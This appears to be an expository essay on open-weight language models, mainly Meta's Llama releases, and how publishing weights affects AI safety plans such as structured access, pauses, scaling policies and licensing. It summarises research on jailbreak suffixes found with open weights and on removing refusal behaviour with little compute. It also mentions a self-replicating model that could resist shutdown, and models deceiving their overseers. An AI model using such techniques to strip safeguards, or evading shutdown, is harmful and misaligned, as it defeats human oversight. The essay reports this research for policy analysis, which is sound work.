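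The measured lag depends on the test. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI thought a plausible reason was that open developers tune their models harder for public benchmarks, and warned that its own index might therefore understate the lag. The index might also understate the lag because closed developers don't always release their best models. At the low end, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used another index to calculate a lag of about two to three and a half months for recent models.

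Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a newer estimate for hacking, from October 2026, which put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the frontier. That is at the high end of AISI's range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A lag of a few months can mean such a large gap because some closed models improved abruptly in April 2026. AISI cautioned that its figure didn't predict whether open models would make the same jump.

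### Alpaca and the chatbots of 2023

LLaMA was a base model, and other people soon turned it into chatbots. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 using one of OpenAI's models to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and good replies. They then trained LLaMA 7B on the examples, which took about three hours and cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the resulting model, Alpaca, about as often as they preferred the OpenAI model that had generated the examples.

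A group led by Berkeley researchers followed with Vicuna, made by training LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They reported that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. Later in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues, also at Berkeley, gave good reason to doubt such figures in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy, and that human raters often missed the difference.

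Alpaca and Vicuna were less capable than they looked, but they showed how cheaply a small team could adapt a published model. Companies also adapted Llama 2. Within days of its release, Stability AI published Stable Beluga 2, a version that scores about three points higher than Meta's own chat model on Epoch's index.

### Distillation from the 405B model

Alpaca was an early case of distillation, with an OpenAI model as the teacher and LLaMA as the student. Llama 3.1 405B gave the public a much stronger teacher, and its licence permitted distillation. Meta had already used the 405B model to improve its own 8B and 70B models. Mowshowitz expected distillation to be the main use outside Meta as well, because few people would want to pay to run such a large model when they could buy access to GPT-4o or Claude. He thought the model would mostly "help those behind in AI build AIs".

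Holding the teacher's weights makes distillation more effective. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, perhaps 60 per cent to one word, 25 per cent to another and a little to thousands of others. Someone who runs the teacher can record all these probabilities and train the student to reproduce them, which gives the student more information than the text alone. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only the text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. In 2024 Arcee AI, an American start-up, used the 405B model's token probabilities to distil it into an 8B model.

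Developers also trained Llama models on the output of other models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that reasoned at length, as o1 did. Alongside it, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. Two were built on Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and four on Alibaba's Qwen models.

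### Old weights can improve

DeepSeek's small models show that tests run on the day of release don't measure everything a set of weights can later be trained to do. The 8B model started from weights that Meta had published in July 2024, when few people outside the leading companies knew how to train a model to reason at length. DeepSeek reported that, after its further training, the model solved 50 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o. The improvement was uneven, and on graduate-level science questions the model was only about level with GPT-4o.

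This kind of training soon required very little data and computing time. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) trained a 32B Qwen model on just 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Its score on the same competition rose from 27 to 57 per cent.

A developer can't know in advance how large such gains will be, which matters most for a model it can't withdraw. But the gains depended on newer, stronger models to write the solutions, and by January 2025 anyone who wanted an open reasoning model could download R1. The improved Llama models mainly added convenience, since an 8B model runs on a home computer while R1 needs a powerful server. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year,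 according to its list of work on open models.

### Safety research on the weights

Some safety research is possible only with the weights. AISI includes part of its own work on model transparency in this category.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the open model Vicuna to search for strings of odd-looking text that made a model answer harmful requests. Their method needs the weights to calculate how changing each token would affect the model's answer. The strings they found also worked, to varying degrees, on the closed models ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

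A year later, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, including several of Meta's. In each model they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether it refused a request. When they erased the pattern, the model rarely refused anything. This is one of the clearer results about how safety training works inside a model, and it also showed how to remove that training with little compute.

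### The Chinese military researchers

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13B Llama model. They had trained it further for conversations and questions about military matters, and hoped it could help gather intelligence and inform decisions. In their June 2024 paper, they claimed it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. They didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether the military used the tool.

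Meta said that any such use was unauthorised. It also argued that a single "outdated" version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a senior research executive at Meta, noted that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogues and doubted that so little data had achieved much.

The evidence mostly supports Meta in playing the story down, though the company had an obvious interest in doing so. Llama 2 13B scores 105 on Epoch's index, while Alibaba's Qwen-14B, from September 2023, scores 112. By the time the paper appeared, the researchers could have used a better Chinese model of about the same size. Reuters's account is good evidence that the licence did not stop a foreign military from using Llama, but weak evidence that Llama made that military stronger. Both the original LLaMA and Llama 2 came in a 13B size, and if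 the researchers used the original, they probably got their copy from the leak.

Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. This was an exception to its ban on military use. Meta was probably preparing the announcement before the story came out, since it named more than a dozen partner companies.

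### What would have happened without Meta?

One way to estimate Meta's effect is to look at how soon another developer published a model as good. The Emirati model Falcon came out three months after LLaMA, and Christopher Manning of Stanford considered it better. Llama 2 70B scores 113 on Epoch's index. By the end of September 2023, Alibaba and the French start-up Mistral had published much smaller models that score 112 and 111, and in November the Chinese company 01.AI published Yi-34B, which scores 117.

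Competing open models followed the 405B model even sooner. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 the day after its release, though only for research. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which businesses could use, followed in September with a score of 129.4, slightly above the 405B model's. In December DeepSeek-V3 reached 133. If these companies would have released the same models without Meta, each Meta release made open models of a given capability available at most about four months earlier.

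That condition is doubtful, especially for the earlier models. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta. DeepSeek wrote that the design of its first language model largely followed LLaMA's. Hobbyists built tools for running Llama that later worked for other models too. Once Meta had published weights, other companies also had a commercial reason to do so, because customers could already get a good model for free. Meta's effect on diffusion in 2023 was therefore probably larger than it appears from the dates, by an amount nobody can measure.

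Meta's releases contributed little directly to the best open models of 2026. Early that year, Lambert observed in Interconnects that the open models people compared with the frontier now all came from China, whereas previously they had almost always been Llamas. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, only equalled the score DeepSeek-V3 had reached a little over three months earlier, and Meta has since withheld the weights of its leading model, Muse Spark. If Meta had never published anything, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still have had the money and skill to train strong models, but they might have been less inclined to release the weights.

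## Which coordination plans did a deliberate release undercut?

Meta's releases were a problem for people planning how to make advanced AI safe. Many of their plans assumed that only a handful of developers would be able to build or hold the most advanced models. In that case, a few companies and governments could agree on precautions that would cover nearly every model that mattered.

When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, anyone with a suitable server could run the model, but nobody else gained the chips Meta had used to train it. The release therefore undercut plans that depended on only a few developers having such models more than plans that depended on only a few being able to train them.

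### Theft, leak and deliberate release

Weights can leave a developer's control in three ways. A thief can break into the company's computers and copy the weights. Someone with permission to hold the files can leak them, as an approved LLaMA applicant apparently did. Or the developer can publish them on purpose, as Meta did with Llama 2 and its successors.

Planners paid a lot of attention to theft. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-led the grant maker Open Philanthropy, described his plan for advanced AI in an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. The plan had four main parts: research on making AI do what people intend, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security.

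Better security makes theft harder and helps prevent leaks. A company can give copies to fewer people, check who they are, and mark each copy so it can trace a leak. If Meta had let researchers use LLaMA remotely, as the senators later suggested, no applicant would have had the files to leak.

Security against hackers and disloyal insiders doesn't stop a company from publishing its own model. Other people can only try to change the company's mind or get a government to forbid the release. In 2023 critics failed to persuade Meta, and US law did not stop it. But a deliberate release is public, so defenders know which model attackers might have and can test it themselves, whereas a government that steals a model may keep the theft secret for years.

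### Karnofsky's plan for using a lead

In 2022 Karnofsky considered what a careful company should do if it was about to build AI that could automate most scientific research. He compared its position to racing through a minefield where one explosion could kill all the runners. The company might cause a catastrophe itself by hurrying, but if it waited, a less careful competitor might get there first and cause one.

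Karnofsky hoped that careful developers would get ahead and use their lead well. In his main scenario, a company has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. It spends this time making its AI safe, then has the AI find security holes, improve safety methods and watch for dangerous systems. Meanwhile, an international agency monitors other AI projects and, if necessary, asks governments to shut some down. Karnofsky wanted companies to share safety methods widely but guard their weights, since anyone who stole the weights would more or less have the system.

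If a competitor then publishes an equally capable model, the careful company loses its lead over everyone else. It had already lost its lead over that competitor when the competitor built the model. The agency could perhaps inspect three or four companies with enormous data centres, but it could not find every private copy. Agreements between companies would also achieve less. Karnofsky had suggested that competitors might merge or buy shares in one another to reduce the pressure to race, but this would not restrain the people who had downloaded the weights.

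If the published model is a year behind, most of Karnofsky's plan still works. The careful company has time to fix security holes before attackers get an AI that can find them, and its own systems stay stronger than anything people run privately. He acknowledged that even a large advantage might not be enough if attacking turned out to be much easier than defending. Careful developers would then have to prevent almost every dangerous deployment, and a lag in open models would only give them more time to do it.

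In early 2026, Epoch measured an average lag of four months, which is shorter than the minimum lead in Karnofsky's scenario. The comparison is rough, because he was writing about far more powerful AI and because a company may have a model for months before releasing it. But it suggests that a careful company could not count on the time he described.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them a copy. He cited GPT-3 as an early example, since OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and approved the applications that outside programmers built with it. He compared this to laboratories that make DNA to order, which can check each order before filling it.

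Under structured access, a developer limits who may use a model and what they may do with it. The developer also has to stop people from altering or reproducing the model, because otherwise they could make a version without the limits. Shevlane thought this was much easier when the model stayed on the developer's servers. He described some ways to protect a model on a user's own computer, such as making it perform badly if anyone changes its weights, but called this an "uphill struggle". Meta had little use for such methods, since it wanted people to adapt Llama.

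He also explained why developers can't solve the problem by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they released the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had the complete system, while the rest couldn't generate any text. According to Shevlane, no amount of information lets people do only beneficial things with a model. He added that a developer can't take back information it has shared or be sure that the recipients it trusts will keep it private. About a year later, LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them with selected researchers.

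When one company deliberately releases a model, other companies' controls remain in place but become less useful. OpenAI can still refuse to serve a fraudster, but the fraudster can turn to a published model that does the job equally well. If the published model is worse at the job, OpenAI's refusal still prevents some harm. The effect therefore depends on the published model's ability at the particular dangerous task, which may have little to do with how far it is behind the frontier. For example, a model two years behind the best could still write good phishing messages.

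Shevlane expected people to object that structured access would concentrate power in AI companies, which was LeCun's main worry. He replied that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it as they like but no say over what others do with it. Sharing that power, he argued, would require governments or independent bodies to help decide who gets access to what. He also doubted that less powerful people would gain most from free access to AI. He wrote that making handcuffs widely available would benefit the police, because only they may arrest people, and that an employee can't ask to use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

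Shevlane was right that downloading Llama gives nobody a vote on how other people use it. But the shared decision-making he wanted largely didn't exist when Meta released Llama 2. In practice, most people could choose between a model they controlled and one OpenAI controlled, so his reply doesn't fully answer LeCun.

### A joint pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

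More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque. Mostaque headed Stability AI, which had released Stable Diffusion openly. He could sign without contradicting himself because the letter was about training powerful new systems and did not ask companies to keep their existing ones closed.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and that six months was too short for others to catch up. This was correct for open models, since Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4.

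Meta could have released Llama 2 during this pause without breaking its terms, since the model was much weaker than GPT-4. Its 2023 releases therefore did less damage to the pause than to structured access. A developer that refused to take part would have defeated the plan even if it had kept its model closed. Publishing the model would also have let everyone else use it and put the companies that had paused under more pressure to resume. The coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed later in 2023 had the same weakness, because it also needed the leading developers to take part.

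Publishing a model as good as GPT-4 during the pause could also have let people improve it with training runs too small for the pause to cover. The institute suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation. This makes sense for new base models, which need huge numbers of chips that governments could plausibly find, but less sense for improvements to a model that people already have. The reasoning training that researchers gave a published model in early 2025, for example, took far less computation than any threshold meant for frontier models.

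A lag would have protected a short pause much better than a long one. After a year or two, several more developers might have reached GPT-4's level, and the institute would have had to persuade all of them to stop there.

### Responsible scaling policies

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, describes a policy a company can adopt on its own. The company states which dangerous capabilities its current protections could handle. It regularly tests its models for warning signs and promises to stop deploying them, or to stop building more capable ones, if the tests show that its protections are no longer good enough.

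One of METR's examples was a model that could help people develop biological weapons. The company would have to make sure no user could get this help and nobody could steal the weights. If it couldn't control use, it would have to stop using the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing such models until its security improved.

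A company that followed these rules could not publish the model, because doing so would give up both protections. A good responsible scaling policy therefore prevents the company that adopts it from deliberately releasing a dangerous model. But another capable developer with a weak policy, or none, could publish a similar model, and a would-be attacker could then get the help that the careful company withheld.

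METR's other example was a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to new situations without human help. METR thought that even a few human supporters might make such a system impractical to shut down. Until society had good defences, a developer would need very strong security to keep the weights from getting out. If one company published the weights of such a model, everyone else's security would be nearly irrelevant to this risk.

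METR had considered the risk that careful companies would slow down while others rushed ahead. It suggested that a company might continue if its competitors' work was unacceptably dangerous and the company had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

This exception could keep a careful company from falling behind, but it would not remove a dangerous model from anyone's computer. Companies could also abuse it, because those that want to continue have a financial interest in deciding that their competitors are dangerous. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and presented them as a first step that would give companies and governments practice before they wrote binding rules.

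The tests keep much of their value if open models lag behind closed ones. When a leading company finds a dangerous capability in its own model, it learns roughly what people may be able to download later. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, put the gap at about six months and argued that, if the closed models were safe, their developers could use that time to warn people and prepare. He thought defenders would have the advantage even after open models caught up. Using the time this way depends on governments taking the warning seriously and on the company being willing to publicise bad news about its own product.

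### The unilateralist's curse

One developer acting alone could disrupt each of these plans. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analysed a more general version of this problem, in which several people want only what is best for everyone, and each can take an action that would affect everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best.

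People can misjudge an action's benefits, and it takes only one of them to act. If the action is harmful, the person who takes it is probably the one who most overestimated its benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because nobody else thought the item was worth the price. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist’s curse* includes the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

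As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five developers have similar models and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, so

chance of at least one release = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten such developers, the chance of a release would be about 65 per cent. If a sixth developer committed to releasing its weights joined the original five, the chance would be 100 per cent, even if the other five promised never to release anything. Meta was close to being this sixth developer in 2023 and 2024, although Zuckerberg said he would continue only as long as openness helped the company.

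The 41 per cent figure assumes that the developers decide independently, but real companies read the same research and watch one another. If the five always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 10 per cent. A release by one could also make the others more likely to follow. If a sixth developer is committed to releasing, a release will happen whatever the other five decide.

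The unilateralist's curse describes Meta's effect on the plans better than its reasons for publishing. Bostrom and his co-authors assumed that everyone wanted the common good, so if most of them held back, that was evidence that the action was a bad idea. But OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep their models closed even if publishing them was safe, so Meta couldn't learn much about the danger from their decisions. Meta also expected to benefit commercially from publishing, so its decision doesn't show that it had misjudged the danger.

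*Unilateralist's curse* suggests that members of a group could discuss the decision first, defer to the others, or use a group procedure such as a vote. Suppose each of the five developers in the illustration has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful release to be good, and assume again that their mistakes are independent. If a release needs three votes out of five, the chance that they approve it by mistake falls to just under 1 per cent. This helps only if all the developers accept the vote.

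The same structure can also prevent good releases, because one overcautious developer can block any release that needs everyone's consent. If five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the group would block a good release 41 per cent of the time. Some writers on the forum LessWrong have called this the heckler's veto. OpenAI had no such veto over Meta, but an international agreement that required unanimous approval could create one. A majority vote would make this mistake rarer too.

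Bostrom and his co-authors admitted that their advice to conform might not have worked well in the past, because defying one's contemporaries often led to important progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples. It recommends arguing about the specific harm an action might do instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone.

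This is good advice for judging Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, where the evidence of serious harm was weak. But publishing weights differs from most of the historical examples because nobody can undo it. If Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, doctors could have stopped. The case for consulting others first gets stronger as the possible harm gets larger, even if most people who act alone turn out to be right.

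### What had people foreseen?

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) described some of these problems before Meta trained its first LLaMA model. Bostrom thought the short-term effects of more openness were mostly good and the long-term effects much harder to judge. He considered openness about safety measures and goals probably beneficial. But he thought openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities might intensify competition just as advanced AI was arriving, so that a developer could not win the race if it used any safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance.

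A developer with a one-year lead can spend six months on a safety method and stay ahead. If openness cuts the lead to three months, the same method puts the developer behind. The Llama releases probably shortened leads less among the top developers than Bostrom's argument might suggest, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing closely. Meta mainly helped the developers behind them. It also published a good deal about its safety training, a kind of openness Bostrom favoured.

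People who worried about AI did not all want it closed. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people disagreed about openness both within and outside the AI safety community. She considered the fear of concentrated power justified. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter.

The critics of 2016 had also imagined a somewhat different technology. Alexander, one of them, recalled that they had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to run their own frontier laboratory. He found this more frightening than the present situation, in which he thought people could use an open model but not improve it. Later reasoning models built on Llama show that he overstated the limits on improving it, but training a new frontier model still took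 far more chips than most people with a copy of Llama could get.

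## How did safety strategists change their plans?

After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, some people who worked on AI safety tried to stop releases of open weights, or wanted governments to license the most capable models. Others accepted releases as long as the models stayed below a stated level of danger. A third group assumed that dangerous abilities would spread regardless and looked for ways to prepare, and a fourth thought that open weights made AI safer. Most of them agreed that Llama 2 itself was not very dangerous, so they were mainly arguing about future models.

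### The protest at Meta's office

On 29 September 2023 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) reproduces the announcement, in which the organisers called on Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of its weights. Elmore argued that nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be unsafe. She wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines or aeroplanes, so that developers would have to make it safe before releasing it. She also criticised LeCun for not worrying about bad actors getting powerful AI, even AI as capable as a human.

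Before the protest, a critic who shared her worries objected online to her description of Meta's existing models as unsafe. The critic expected the Llama models to do more good than harm, and feared that false alarms would count against safety advocates five or ten years later, when they asked for laws against much greater dangers. The critic suggested that she instead protest Meta's policy of releasing future models.

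Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later ones would be worse. Another commenter defended her on tactical grounds, arguing that the public rarely notices the difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy. This is probably true of people walking past a protest, but less true of researchers and officials, who were more likely to remember a mistaken warning.

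Elmore dropped one complaint, that Llama wasn't really open source, after critics pointed out that it conflicted with her other demands because Meta could have answered it by publishing even more. Before the protest, she said that the danger of releasing weights had been harder to explain than she expected, and that she would probably devote her next several events to a general pause. Meta continued to release models.

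### Licensing the most capable models

In July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed controlling dangerous models through law. The paper argued that such models needed special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. It recommended that governments require developers to report what they were building, and that they set and enforce safety standards, possibly by licensing the release or even the development of the most capable models.

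Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety. They wanted the rules to cover any model that could have such abilities, because nobody could reliably predict which models would. As a first approximation, they suggested covering models trained with a very large amount of computation.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues applied similar reasoning to open weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most AI development, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Developers might be able to publish them safely later, once society had better defences.

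Seger and colleagues mainly argued that openness helps defenders less with AI models than with ordinary software, which also counts against Zuckerberg's later comparison with Linux. They also asked whether developers could provide the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access to a closed model or giving the public a say in how companies develop AI. They admitted that these alternatives had shortcomings.

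Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, published the best-known objection to licensing that July. He had given feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation* but disagreed with its approach. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a general-purpose computer, which nobody can certify as safe because its effects depend on what people do with it. He argued that a regulator who wanted a guarantee would have to restrict access to the model itself, which would leave a very powerful technology in the hands of big companies and governments. He preferred to regulate harmful uses. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which stood to gain from restrictions on open competitors, and these ties did not help the case for licensing.

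Supporters of licensing can reply that the rules would cover only a few of the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues had warned against overregulation. Regulating how models are used also works much better for a hospital than for an anonymous person with a private copy. But neither point removes Howard's worry about who would control the few restricted models. People who think those models could help kill millions will accept more concentration of power than people who think they are only better chatbots.

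### Accepting releases up to a threshold

Thresholds were meant to let people with such different expectations agree on a rule. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) described how a developer or regulator could name a dangerous ability, which he called a tripwire, and commit to certain precautions if a model has it. People who expect the ability soon could accept the rule because the precautions would apply once a model had it, and people who don't expect it could accept the rule because it would require little beyond testing until then.

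His main example was a model that could advise a would-be attacker on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model would cross the tripwire if it gave this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon that did catastrophic damage. The developer would then have to make sure that determined users couldn't get such advice from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain the weights, and publishing the weights would violate both requirements.

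The ideal test would be an uplift study in which ordinary people tried to build a real weapon. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky suggested substitutes. Researchers could use a harmless organism that presents similar laboratory problems. They could also have a human expert play a future AI and answer beginners' questions in a chat window. Researchers could then use the transcripts to find where expert help matters most and turn those exchanges into quick automatic tests, such as diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph.

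Karnofsky saw a case for forbidding the release of any open model with this ability, but thought open weights could have "enormous benefits". He wrote that a danger might be serious enough to justify better security at OpenAI but not serious enough to justify withholding a model's weights from everyone. Z.AI and Concordia AI later recommended the opposite, a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can reverse an open release. The right threshold depends on how much good the particular model would do and how bad the worst outcome could be.

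Mowshowitz was content with the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 but opposed the policy behind it, because Zuckerberg seemed to intend to keep publishing stronger models until someone stopped him. Mowshowitz would have called the whole thing good if Zuckerberg had set a reasonable limit for the future, even a distant one. He said that few people wanted a world without open models, contrary to what Zuckerberg had implied. Most of the argument was over whether there should be a limit on how capable open models could be.

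Others also welcomed the model but worried about its successors. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, called the release beneficial but rejected Zuckerberg's claim that companies couldn't protect their weights. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had eagerly awaited the model and praised its release, but warned that publishing a frontier model would soon be irresponsible and dangerous.

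A threshold works only if someone sets it, properly tests models against it and makes developers obey it. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it concluded that they weren't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that this standard changes over time and that OpenAI had set it for itself without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

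Karnofsky accepted that voluntary promises would not be enough and that the system would eventually need regulation, probably with international coordination. He suggested that, in the meantime, companies could include an escape clause like the one METR had proposed. This clause has the same weakness as METR's when a competitor publishes its weights.

Tests on the day of release can also miss capabilities that a model gains later. Researchers later found cheap ways to train older models to reason, so a model might pass the test and cross the threshold a year afterwards. A commenter on a 2025 LessWrong post about open models proposed limiting the computation used to train them instead, because that amount doesn't change after release. Someone replied that such a limit came too late for Llama 3. Karnofsky proposed leaving a margin, so that precautions begin when tests show that a model is nearing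 the tripwire. A developer about to publish weights would need a much wider margin than one that could tighten its controls later.

Thresholds also require people to know what existing models can do. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, argued in July 2023 that publishing information about their capabilities made AI safer overall, even if it attracted more investment to the field. His argument supports publishing test results, but not necessarily weights.

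### Assuming that dangerous abilities will spread

Even if Meta had never released a model, other developers would eventually have been able to build one as good for less money. Chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown studied the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If the cost halves every *d* years, then

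cost after *t* years = original cost × (1/2)^(*t*/*d*)

If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every year, a group with $1 million could train an equally good model after about 6.6 years. Pilz, Heim and Brown called this the access effect. They also described a performance effect, where a company still spending $100 million can build a much better model than before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead and discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

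When a developer publishes the weights, the small group in this example can use the model immediately instead of waiting 6.6 years. But if the ability was going to spread anyway, keeping the weights secret would only have delayed this. Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted the leading companies to test for dangerous abilities and share what they learned. They wanted governments to prepare for many people to have those abilities, and perhaps to slow the spread of the most dangerous ones.

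Jamie Bernardi, Anderljung, Heim and two co-authors developed the idea further in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against phone fraud, for example, police could deter the criminals, banks could delay suspicious transfers, and insurers could compensate the victims. None of these measures requires control over Llama. Bernardi and his co-authors presented adaptation as an addition to controls on AI, arguing that such controls get harder to apply as more developers emerge and also obstruct good uses.

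Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar position from a different political direction. In a November 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better air filtering against disease and more secure software, without having to trust a central authority. This appeals to people who fear both misuse and concentrated power. But Buterin didn't think it would necessarily be enough, and in January 2025 he suggested that the world might need the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if the danger became great enough.

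In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the time between a leading company first demonstrating an ability and that ability becoming widely available. She argued that trying to stop the spread altogether would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell, and that governments would do better to use the buffer to prepare.

### What fits into twelve months, or four

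How much defenders can do depends on how long the buffer lasts. Suppose a closed model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and an open model with the same ability follows. The times below are invented but plausible. The three months for writing fixes is close to the 90 days that Google's security researchers usually give software makers before publishing a flaw.

| Task | Time needed | Months after the closed model's release |
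|---|---|---|
| Confirm what the model can do | 1 month | 1 |
| Give it to software makers so they can find the flaws | 1 month | 2 |
| Write and test the fixes | 3 months | 5 |
| Get hospitals to install them | 6 months | 11 |

With a 12-month lag, the hospitals finish installing the fixes a month before attackers can download the open model. If the lag is only 4 months, the software makers are still working on the fixes when the model is released, so some hospitals could be unprotected for up to seven months.

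AI could help find flaws and write fixes faster, but hospitals would still need to install the fixes without interrupting treatment. If the company found the ability two months before release and warned software makers at once, defenders would have six months instead of four. Some safety researchers have suggested requiring developers of open models to give defenders remote access for a fixed period before publishing the weights.

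Biology is harder, because an effort as fast as the one behind Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine would only just fit into a year, and defenders wouldn't know in advance which virus to target. Four months might be enough for companies that make DNA to update the lists they use to screen orders, or for a government to buy masks, but it would rarely be enough to pass a law requiring every company to screen.

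This approach, which was always better suited to software than to pandemics, therefore looked better in late 2024, when Epoch estimated a lag of about a year, than in early 2026, when it measured an average of four months. However, Epoch calculated the two estimates differently.

### The objection that nobody would use the time well

An early 2025 LessWrong post, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, criticised this reliance on open models lagging behind closed ones. Its author had visited Constellation, a centre for AI safety research, in August 2024 and asked several researchers about AI systems that might act against human wishes. Most worried much less about open models than about the systems inside leading companies. They thought any such behaviour would appear first in a more capable closed model, and that the world would have time to react before an open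 model caught up.

The post's author doubted nearly every step of this reasoning. Companies might not report a serious problem, particularly in a model they hadn't released. Researchers had no agreed standard for what counted as serious, and had already disagreed about experiments in which models deceived their overseers. Even if one company reported a problem, another might keep releasing open models, and a single dangerous one would create most of the risk. Governments would have less than a year to agree on restrictions, which would have to be worldwide and might require extreme surveillance to enforce.

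The post's author thought the surveillance would be intolerable and said they did not support regulating open-source AI at the time. They wanted researchers to look for other solutions before the choice became urgent.

In the best reply, a commenter who studied ways to control untrustworthy AI argued that even if some people run dangerous models without precautions, the world is better off if the most powerful developers have their own models under control, because those models can help defend against the others. This works only if the defenders are strong enough and the damage doesn't happen too quickly. Another commenter noted that someone who downloads a model doesn't get the computing power to run thousands of copies, which limits what a small group can do. But a third pointed out that getting instructions for a weapon takes very little computing power.

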